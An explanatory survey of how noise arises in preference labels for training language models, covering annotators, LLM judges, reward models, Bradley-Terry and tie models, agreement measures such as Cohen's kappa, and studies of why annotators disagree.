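# Label noise in preference data for language models: how annotators, LLM judges and reward models produce it

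## How a preference label is made

A preference label records that one response to a prompt is better than another. A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which teaches it to write fluently but also to reproduce the harmful and useless text the corpus contains. Developers then use preference labels to train the model to produce more of the responses people want. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although much of the feedback now comes from other models.

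Comparisons suit this job because recognising the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one. They also work where no correct answer exists. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a short poem about an optimistic goldfish.

### From a prompt to a stored pair

Lambert sent the goldfish request to two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in February 2025. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets. The other rhymed more loosely and mentioned the three-second memory that goldfish supposedly have. Developers building a dataset often draw both responses from the model they are training, which can answer the same prompt differently each time because it picks each word partly at random.

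Next, a labeler, which may be a person (an annotator) or another model, picks one. If the labeler picks the couplets, the dataset gains a preference pair that contains the prompt, the couplets under "chosen" and the looser poem under "rejected".

"Chosen" means only "better than the other response". Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that both responses may be correct, or both wrong. Some labeling forms use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced annotators to pick one response. With either scale, developers mostly reduce the answer to a single bit before training, so the stored pair usually doesn't record how strong the preference was.

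### Who or what picks the winner

Human annotators are the original source of preference labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five annotators judged each comparison independently, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also declare neither response valid, in which case the team dropped the comparison.

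The team then kept the three marks closest to each other, discarded the comparison if those marks were more than 2 points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. If three annotators gave the goldfish poems −2, −1 and −1, the average of −1.33 would round to −1 and the first poem would win. Marks of −1, −1 and +1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0, so the result is a tie even though each annotator had to pick a poem. NVIDIA publishes such ties but excludes them when it trains reward models.

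Human annotators are slow and expensive, so many developers now prompt a language model to judge responses instead. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge to train a family of Japanese models. For each prompt, they drew four responses from the model in training, and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each one, in most cases for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring response became "chosen" and the lowest "rejected", with ties broken randomly using a fixed seed. The team kept a helpfulness pair only if its top score was above 6 and its two scores were at least 2 apart. Four goldfish poems with scores of 8, 7, 7 and 5 would therefore yield one pair, the 8 against the 5, while scores of 8, 8, 7 and 7 would yield none. The process produced roughly 150,000 pairs for each of the two model sizes.

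A judge can score responses one at a time (pointwise judging) or compare two side by side (pairwise judging). In *FinTrace* (2026), a project on financial tasks that require software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared a model's attempt with a reference solution, in random order, and returned a win for one side or a tie. The developers kept only the comparisons that the reference won, so the judge mostly confirmed a label they already had in mind.

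Developers train a reward model on earlier preference pairs to output one number for any response, rather than a written verdict. The response with the higher number becomes the preferred one. *BEACON* (2025) uses one of the simplest versions, which scores 16 responses to a prompt, pairs the highest with the lowest, and drops the prompt if all 16 scores are identical.

The developers of the Swiss model Apertus used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score ten responses from Apertus along with responses from several other models (*Apertus*, 2025). They then took one response that scored higher than all ten of Apertus's own and one that scored below the 20th percentile of those ten. In some of their experiments, these two served directly as "chosen" and "rejected". Skywork's makers had trained it on 26 million preference pairs that people and AI had curated together, and mistakes in those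 pairs could carry over into its scores and from there into the labels.

Developers switch between kinds of labeler and mix them, and the resulting "chosen" and "rejected" labels don't show whether a person or a model supplied them. For the next version of the Swiss model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) replaced the reward model with an LLM judge that scored responses on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model to score responses to writing prompts, but had people build and annotate the pairs that test whether a response obeys instructions. Developers also combine public datasets. The widely used TuluDPO collection holds 272,898 pairs from more than seven earlier datasets, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025).

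### What training does with the label

The classic use of preference pairs is to train a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI did this with summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and trained the model to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer.

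The link between the numbers and the preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

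loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences. Only the difference counts, so a raw score has no absolute meaning, and adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would change nothing.

The formula also doesn't account for labeling errors, so a wrong label can change the reward model more than a correct one. Suppose the model already scores the better poem 2 points above the worse one. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If the label marks the worse poem as better, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the scores towards the wrong ranking.

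After training the reward model, developers use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Stiennon and colleagues added a penalty for becoming too different from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to a reference copy. DPO needs no separate reward model because it derives an implicit reward from the language model's own probabilities and uses that reward in the Bradley-Terry formula (*ξ-DPO*, 2026).

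### Measuring agreement

The easiest way to check a set of labels is to have two labelers judge the same pairs and calculate the percentage on which they agree. This figure, called percentage agreement, overstates how reliable the labelers are, because two people choosing by coin flip would still agree half the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

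kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If two labelers agree on 65% of pairs and each picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30, which means the labelers achieved 30% of the possible improvement over chance.

Percent agreement can be very misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports on two LLM judges that graded the same answers. They agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer contained a given piece of critical information, with a kappa of 0.63. They agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer disclosed that something was missing, but kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 51% in the first case and 75% in the second, where most answers got the same mark.

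Preference pairs mostly escape this problem, provided that developers shuffle which response comes first. Kappas are still hard to compare across datasets. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but this is a weighted kappa, in which a slight disagreement on the six-mark scale from −3 to +3 counts much less than a large one. They also calculated it after removing the outlying marks and the most disputed comparisons, so it is weak evidence of how often the annotators agreed to begin with.

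### Better by which standard

Agreement is also different from correctness. Two judges with the same weakness for long answers will agree with each other and may both be wrong. But "wrong" needs a standard, and preference data does not come with one in the way that a set of arithmetic problems does. Researchers use four:

- The annotator's own stable preference. A label is wrong if the annotator misread something, clicked the wrong button or would normally choose the other response. Lambert warns that preferences drift during and after labeling, so this target may itself move.
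- The majority of some population. A label is wrong if most members of the group would choose the other way.
- The judgment of an expert or researcher. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they checked their hired labelers against themselves.
- An objective fact, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or whether a program passes its tests. Here developers can build pairs automatically, with a correct solution as "chosen" and an incorrect one as "rejected".

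The standards can conflict in ordinary cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and such a label can still accurately record what the labeler liked.

Test sets for LLM judges and reward models also differ in where their labels come from. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), MT-Bench uses majority votes, JudgeBench uses verifiable answers, and PPE uses some verified answers and some verdicts from a single person. A labeler that is 80% accurate on one of these test sets may not be 80% accurate on another.

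Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right standard depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely spell out. Annotators may stand in for the designers, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI took the first view of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, when its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences". Kappa, which measures agreement between annotators, makes sense as a quality check if they are all aiming at the designers' view or at a fact. Coyne considers it out of place when annotators represent a varied population, because they shouldn't be expected to agree. Whether their disagreement counts as error is a separate dispute.

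One pair of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues shows how a label can be both right and wrong. A woman wrote on Reddit that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother had left when she was 14, and she was afraid of breaking down in the shop in front of her future mother-in-law. She was also having trouble getting her bridal party together. Summary A said she had doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party's ability to get things done. Summary B said only that she thought she would turn into "a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

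Four labelers chose A and three chose B, so the label "A is better" is correct by majority vote. It is wrong by factual accuracy, because the woman never says that she has doubts about trying on dresses, while everything in B is accurate. But B misses most of the post, and labelers were instructed to value capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, which favours A. The three who chose B may well have reported their own preference faithfully. The researchers picked this example from ten disputed comparisons because it shows the conflict between these standards clearly, so it doesn't indicate how often they conflict. If one labeler had switched from A to B, the majority label would have been "B is better".

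## Why close pairs yield ties and reversed labels

Some preference pairs give a labeler little basis for choosing. In one pair from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of over 160,000 pairs, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the rejected one is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses this pair as an example of one that people might well call a tie. Ten reward models scored the two responses almost identically, with an average margin of 0.0027. A careful annotator could pick either response, and might pick the other one a week later.

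### Gap, shift and error

A simple model describes how labels on such pairs come about:

perceived gap = quality gap + shift + random error.

The quality gap is how much better response A is than response B by the standard in use, and it is negative if B is better. The shift moves the perceived gap in the same direction every time, as when an LLM judge favours whichever response comes first. The random error varies between judgments.

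The labeler picks A if the perceived gap is above some threshold t, picks B if it is below −t, and otherwise reports a tie. A forced choice removes the tie option. The simplest assumption is that the labeler then picks whichever response seems better, however small the perceived gap, which amounts to setting t to zero.

### From handwriting to taste tests

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the precursor of this model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions won't always prefer the same one. He explained this by proposing that how good each sample seems to a person fluctuates around a usual value, following a normal curve. The person prefers whichever sample seems better at that moment, and the closer the two usual values are, the more often the fluctuations reverse their order.

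This let Thurstone work backwards from choices to distances. In the simplest version, all samples fluctuate independently and by the same amount, and

S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂.

S₁ and S₂ are the samples' usual values, measured in standard deviations of one sample's fluctuations. The number x₁₂ is the point on the normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of choices for sample 1. If a teacher prefers sample 1 in 69% of comparisons, x₁₂ is 0.5 and the samples are 0.71 units apart. If the choices split evenly, the distance is zero.

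Ralph Bradley and M. E. Terry proposed their own model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in his review *Paired Comparisons*, notes that Ernst Zermelo had apparently found the formula first, in 1929, for chess tournaments. Bradley came to it through taste tests, where no instrument can measure what the judges are comparing. The model differs from Thurstone's mainly in that its random error follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one. The two curves have nearly the same shape, and Bradley reports that the models give very similar results in practice. One version of the model, also covered in his review, treats the advantage of being tasted first as a constant added to the gap.

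Thurstone wrote his law for a single observer but thought it would usually hold for a group, unless prejudices about particular features split the group. Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper has an example of such a split, in which two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one judge and 7 of 10 with the other. When the results are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons each, which makes the roasts look similar in quality. Pooled labels can therefore make a disagreement about taste look like a close pair.

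### How often the worse response wins

Under the Bradley-Terry model, with no shift and a forced choice, the probability of a reversed label is 1 / (1 + e^gap). The last column of the table adds a separate source of error, discussed below, in which 5% of labels flip by accident after the labeler has decided.

| Gap in reward | Reversed labels | Reversed labels with 5% accidental flips |
|---|---|---|
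| 0.2 | 45% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 39% |
| 1 | 27% | 29% |
| 2 | 12% | 16% |
| 3 | 5% | 9% |

The reversals in the middle column are part of the model, and a reward model can't learn the size of the gap without them. Suppose 100 labelers judge a pair with a gap of 0.5. About 62 will choose the better response and 38 the worse one, and log(62/38) gives a gap of 0.49. If a developer deleted those 38 labels to clean the data, all the remaining labels would agree, and training could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit. Most real pairs have only one label, so a reward model has to learn these proportions from many similar pairs.

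Thurstone's law uses the proportion of judgments that go the same way. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he explains that these are not proportions of "correct" judgments, because the law needs no outside measure of the thing judged. A person who prefers the looser goldfish poem one day in three has not necessarily made a mistake on those days.

Clicking the wrong button, by contrast, is equally likely at any gap, so these accidental flips add reversed labels mainly on pairs that should have been easy. In the table, they barely change the share of reversed labels for a gap of 0.2 but nearly double it for a gap of 3. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the labels in the last row would estimate the gap at 2.3 instead of 3. A reversed label on an easy pair is therefore much better evidence of carelessness than one on a close pair.

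Majority votes reduce the effect of random error but not of a shift shared by all labelers. With a gap of 0.5, a single label is wrong 38% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of five labels is wrong 28% of the time, and a majority of 101 less than 1%. Suppose there is also a shift of 1 towards the worse response, perhaps because it is longer and every labeler prefers longer responses. A single label is then wrong 62% of the time, a majority of five 72%, and a majority of 101 more than 99%. With the same shift but a gap of 3, only 12% of single labels would be wrong.

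Which pairs count as close also depends on the size of the labeler's random error. The formula measures gaps relative to that error, so doubling the error has the same effect as halving the gap. If one annotator mislabels a pair 12% of the time, a less attentive annotator with twice the random error would mislabel it 27% of the time.

### A threshold for ties

So far the labeler has always had to choose one of the two items. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, objected that banning ties assumes people can perceive every difference, however small. When experimenters allowed ties, the usual methods ignored them or split them between the two items, equally or at random. The thesis instead added a threshold, t, to Thurstone's model, so that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t.

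P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper did the same for the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, they reasoned that some judges' perception isn't sharp enough to detect small differences. Write g for the gap in reward between A and B, and σ for the logistic function as before. Their model gives

P(A preferred) = σ(g − log θ)

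P(B preferred) = σ(−g − log θ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred).

The parameter θ is at least 1, and log θ is the threshold t. When θ is 1, ties disappear and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good responses tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third when θ is 2 and one half when θ is 3.

In an alternative model that R. R. Davidson proposed in 1970, the probability of a tie is proportional to the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. Ties are again most common between equal responses, but the odds of A against B stay at e^g however many ties there are. If developers discard ties, the remaining labels therefore still give the right gap under Davidson's model, whereas they exaggerate it under Rao and Kupper's. With θ at 2, for example, a true gap of 0.5 would look like 0.66. Bradley found that the two models give very similar results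 in applications and called the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

Human data from 1958 are consistent with this account. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) fitted a model to their responses in which thresholds divide the range of perceived difference into seven bands, one for each point on the scale. With only three bands and a logistic error, this is the Rao-Kupper model.

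On the three of ten brand pairs that were closest together in Agresti's logistic fit, the secretaries reported no preference in 17% of comparisons and preferred the lower-ranked ribbon in 32%. On the three pairs farthest apart, the figures were 9% and 10%. Each group contains only 90 comparisons, and some of the apparent reversals must reflect real differences in taste between secretaries. The fitted threshold was 0.37, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.45.

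### What a forced choice does to a tie

Suppose θ is 2 and response A is better by 0.5. The Rao-Kupper formulas give these results for a labeler who may report a tie:

- 45% of the time, the labeler prefers the better response.
- 23% of the time, the labeler prefers the worse response.
- 32% of the time, the labeler reports a tie.

If the labeler has no tie option and guesses in the 32% of cases that would have been ties, each response gets half of them, so the worse response wins 23% + 16% = 39% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to many such labels would estimate the gap as log(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45, which is smaller than the true gap because of the forced guesses.

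Liu and colleagues derive the general formula. They set the Bradley-Terry probability equal to the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie, and solve for the fitted gap:

fitted gap = g + log[ (2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−g)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−g)) ].

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to g, so it pulls the gap towards zero. Its size never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 when θ is 2. Close pairs lose the largest fraction of their gap. For very small gaps, that fraction is ((θ − 1)/(θ + 1))², or 11% when θ is 2 and 44% when θ is 5. With the secretaries' θ of 1.45, it would be 3%.

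The fitted gap never changes sign, so the better response still gets the higher score. How much the gap shrinks depends on using Rao and Kupper's model. Under Davidson's model, with the same one-third chance of a tie between equal responses, splitting ties evenly would shrink a gap of 0.5 to 0.33.

All of this assumes that the labeler splits ties evenly, which there are good reasons to doubt. Thurstone noticed that when one item is better, small perceived differences in its favour are slightly more common than small differences against it. He ignored the effect because he thought only very refined experiments could detect it. In the example above, 54% of the perceived gaps inside the tie band favour the better response. If a labeler who must choose follows these small gaps instead of guessing, the share of reversed labels drops from 39% to 38% and the fitted gap is exactly 0.5. The shrinkage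 that Liu and colleagues describe therefore depends on the difference between a 50–50 split and a 54–46 split.

Labelers who can't tell two responses apart are more worrying when they choose by habit, such as always picking the longer response or the first one on the screen. The next table shows how each way of resolving ties affects the same pair.

| How the labeler resolves ties | Reversed labels | Fitted gap (true gap 0.5) |
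|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 39% | 0.45 |
| Follows faint leanings | 38% | 0.50 |
| Always picks the better response | 23% | 1.19 |
| Always picks the worse response | 55% | −0.19 |

In the last row, most labels are wrong, so a reward model would learn to rank the worse response higher. Wrong labels become a majority only if the labeler picks the worse response in at least about 85% of ties. Such a labeler could still look reliable on easy pairs, because at a gap of 3 only 7% of judgments fall inside the tie band. Even picking the worse response in every tie would leave only 9% of those labels reversed.

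Liu and colleagues had no human labels with ties, so they couldn't check how people split them. In a simulation with known true rewards and randomly split ties, a reward model that allowed for ties estimated reward gaps more accurately than a Bradley-Terry model. The average improvement was small, at 0.02 when θ was 2 and 0.035 when θ was 10.

They also corrected for the shrinkage while training a small language model on HH-RLHF with DPO. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53% to 60% when they assumed a θ of 5. Their explanation for the gain is doubtful, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and the shrinkage doesn't change that. A θ of 5 is also hard to believe for this dataset, because it implies that even responses with a gap of 3 would tie 19% of the time. When they had two language models mark the ties in HH-RLHF, Llama 3 marked 847 and Qwen2 marked 3,553,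 or roughly 0.5% and 2% of the pairs. LLM judges may undercount ties, but the correction could also have helped by changing the training loss in some other way.

### Training on ties

Many developers avoid the problem by leaving out close pairs, as NVIDIA does with its ties. Chen and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives some theoretical support for preferring clear pairs. It sets an upper limit on regret, the reward lost by picking the response that a fitted reward model ranks highest instead of the truly best one. If ε is the average squared error of the fitted rewards, the limit is proportional to the cube root of ε when nothing is assumed about close pairs. The limit gets closer to ε itself as it becomes rarer for the best response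 to have a close rival. For an ε of 0.001, it falls from 0.1 toward 0.001, ignoring constant factors. The result covers the Bradley-Terry, Thurstone, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. But the tighter limit assumes that close rivals are rare across the prompts on which regret is measured, and deleting close pairs from a training set doesn't make close rivals rarer there.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping close pairs in the data. For two translation tasks, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them against a human reference. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores to make a "tied" pair. In the tied pair, the slightly higher-scoring translation still counted as the winner. The Chinese-to-English task yielded about 16,000 pairs of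 each kind.

The team also used the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's early work. These had no ties, so they first trained a model with DPO on all the pairs. For each post, they then treated the pair with the smallest margin as tied, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse. On all three tasks, the best model came from training on clear pairs alone. Reversed labels can't explain this in the translation tasks, because the winner of every tied pair was chosen using the same metric that was used to evaluate the finished models. A more likely explanation is that DPO treats a slightly better translation the same as a much better one, and trains the model to widen the margin in both cases.

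The researchers then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula inside DPO with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's, and labeled the tied pairs as ties. They set both formulas so that equal responses would tie half the time. For a clear pair, training still widens the margin between the responses, but for a tie it pushes the margin towards zero. With either formula, the damage disappeared. The models reached about the same best quality as those trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

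Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison on HH-RLHF, using ties marked by Llama 3 and Qwen2. Their version of DPO with a Rao-Kupper term beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties in the training data grew, and its advantage was clear when every pair was a tie. These mixtures were artificial, and ties were so rare in the full dataset that the researchers expected them to make little difference there.

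Leaving close pairs out of training can also produce a model that strongly prefers one of two almost equal translations, sometimes the better and sometimes the worse. Chen and colleagues found this when they tested their Chinese-to-English models on new pairs. With the weakest penalty for drifting from the reference model, ordinary DPO on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average margin of 0.7, close to the ideal of zero. But the standard deviation was 13.2, and a margin of 13 amounts to near certainty under Bradley-Terry. Training with ties and the Rao-Kupper formula gave an average of 0.0 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

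The same models differed in how well their margins separated ties from clear wins when the Rao-Kupper rule was used to classify each pair. The model trained only on clear pairs recognised 33% of the ties, while the one trained with ties recognised 72%. But the model trained with ties was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75% compared with 87%. A developer who used the first model to label new data would get confident labels on close pairs and couldn't tell from the margins that many of those labels were close to arbitrary.

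## Disagreement between annotators, and whether it is error

Two people who label the same pair often pick different responses. Stiennon and colleagues published some of the first detailed figures on this in their 2020 work on summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time across the data that trained the reward model, and with each other 72% of the time. These figures exclude comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so random choices would have produced 50% agreement.

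The researchers agreed with each other no more often than labelers agreed with them. On summaries from one small model, two researchers agreed 73% of the time (standard error 4 points), and a labeler and a researcher agreed 77% of the time (standard error 2 points). Agreement between researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model, and rose to about 80% on the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. On pairs that the researchers had discussed, it was about 95%.

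Even these agreement rates took some effort to reach. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had people choose among four summaries, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but hired labelers agreed with them only 46% of the time. Stiennon's team therefore trained every labeler, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers.

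Two annotators can disagree on 28% of pairs when only 17% of their labels are wrong. Suppose each pair has one right answer and every annotator finds it with the same probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a 72% agreement rate means that a² + (1 − a)² = 0.72, which gives a ≈ 0.83 and an error rate of about 17%.

### Why three labelers helped less than expected

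For some pairs, Stiennon and colleagues had enough labels to take a majority of three. This raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each labeler had matched the researcher 72% of the time on every pair, independently of the others, the majority would have matched

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 81%

of the time. The real gain was little more than half of that.

Most of the shortfall disappears if the researchers also make mistakes, because the 81% figure was calculated by treating their choices as correct. If researchers and labelers are each right 83% of the time, a majority vote of three labelers is right 92% of the time but matches a researcher's choice only 78% of the time, because the researcher is sometimes wrong.

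Uneven difficulty would also shrink the gain from majority voting. If labelers match the researcher 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 54% of the time on the rest, the average is still 72%, but the majority vote of three labelers matches only 77% of the time. Voting helps little on pairs where each labeler matches the researcher only slightly more than half the time.

Labelers may also share a standard that the researchers don't. Taking a majority vote would then increase the mismatch between the labelers' and researchers' judgments on some pairs, as with the shared shift in the previous section. Here, however, nobody has established which group is shifted.

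The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. But once the researchers' own mistakes are counted, only about one point of the shortfall remains unexplained, which is less than the uncertainty in the team's other rates. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the two groups wanted different things.

### Agreement rates in later projects

For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected labels on a much wider range of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses at a time and tried to infer what the user had wanted. OpenAI had screened these labelers, partly on how often they agreed with its researchers. A second group, which was not screened, agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labelers did.

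For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let crowdworkers use their own idea of what "helpful" meant and selected them mainly for how well they wrote. Its researchers then labeled about 320 of the same comparisons and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had already dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference, which should have raised agreement. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it.

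*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) shows how much the treatment of ties affects agreement rates. Its 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models and could declare a tie. Two more recent papers also report agreement rates. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared finished work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced it. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments.

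| Material | Who agreed with whom | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Labelers with each other | Dropped | 72% |
| InstructGPT responses (2022) | Screened labelers with each other | Unclear | 73% |
| InstructGPT responses (2022) | Unscreened labelers with each other | Unclear | 77% |
| Anthropic assistant (2022) | Researchers with crowdworkers | None, weakest preferences dropped | 63% |
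| MT-Bench, first answers (2023) | Annotators with each other | Counted | 63% |
| MT-Bench, first answers (2023) | Annotators with each other | Dropped | 81% |
| Professional work (2025) | Experts with each other | Unclear | 71% |
| Persuasive arguments (2026) | Annotators with each other | Unclear | 56% |

The two MT-Bench rates describe the same annotators and the same answers. They differ partly because chance agreement is 33% with three possible verdicts and 50% with two. But kappa also rises, from about 0.45 to 0.62, because dropping ties removes many of the closest pairs. Many of the remaining pairs were easy because the six models ranged from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. The 81% rate therefore doesn't mean that MT-Bench's annotators were more careful than OpenAI's.

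Expertise and time don't remove disagreement either. The professionals in *GDPval* spent more than an hour on the average comparison and agreed only 71% of the time. When people compared persuasive arguments, they agreed on 58% of pairs, whether an LLM judge had rated the two arguments far apart or close together. If disagreement came only from close pairs, people should have agreed more often on the pairs rated far apart, though they may not have found those arguments as far apart as the judge rated them.

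Narrower questions tend to produce more agreement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters who compared replies to people with dementia reached a kappa of 0.52. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators used an explicit four-part procedure to compare attempts at reasoning. They reached a kappa of 0.71, and all three gave the same label to 70 of 100 items. Raters in *MKA* (2026) agreed 99.8% of the time when deciding whether a piece of work met specific factual, numerical or structural requirements. These were pass-or-fail verdicts rather than preferences, but they show that people can agree almost perfectly when a question requires little judgment.

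### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators disagree. The researchers obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had been public only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators, who chose a response or a tie and marked whether their preference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, who rated each response separately from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the differences between these ratings into preferences.

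A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had marked only ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Four annotators judged each MultiPref pair, two of them screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time.

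The 0.39 for HelpSteer2 is much lower than the figure NVIDIA published. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after a contractor had reviewed every annotation at least twice. Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement on the difference between two ratings, which is harder to agree on, and put back the high-disagreement samples that NVIDIA had excluded. As with NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3-Preference, the published kappa partly reflects how the company cleaned the data.

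The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of divergence. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
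| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe one or act as one | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject the premise of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
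| Safety | Whether to list ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' mistakes. The table partly supports this, but the researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied to a pair, with kappas just under 0.6. Pairs that everyone agrees on also often differ in length and format, so a difference in length between two disputed responses doesn't prove that length caused the dispute.

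They also trained several reward models on the two datasets and tested each on 500 pairs it hadn't seen. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most had called a tie. When some annotators had significantly preferred one response and some the other, the margin was 1.34, almost as large as when they agreed.

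Small margins also did not predict disagreement. In MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave a strongly disputed pair a smaller margin than an undisputed one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label, including the dissenting ones, lowered this to 44%, though reward models that predict a spread of scores did better. The margins probably failed because a model is trained on only a few labels for any one pair and relies on features that annotators usually prefer in other pairs, such as length.

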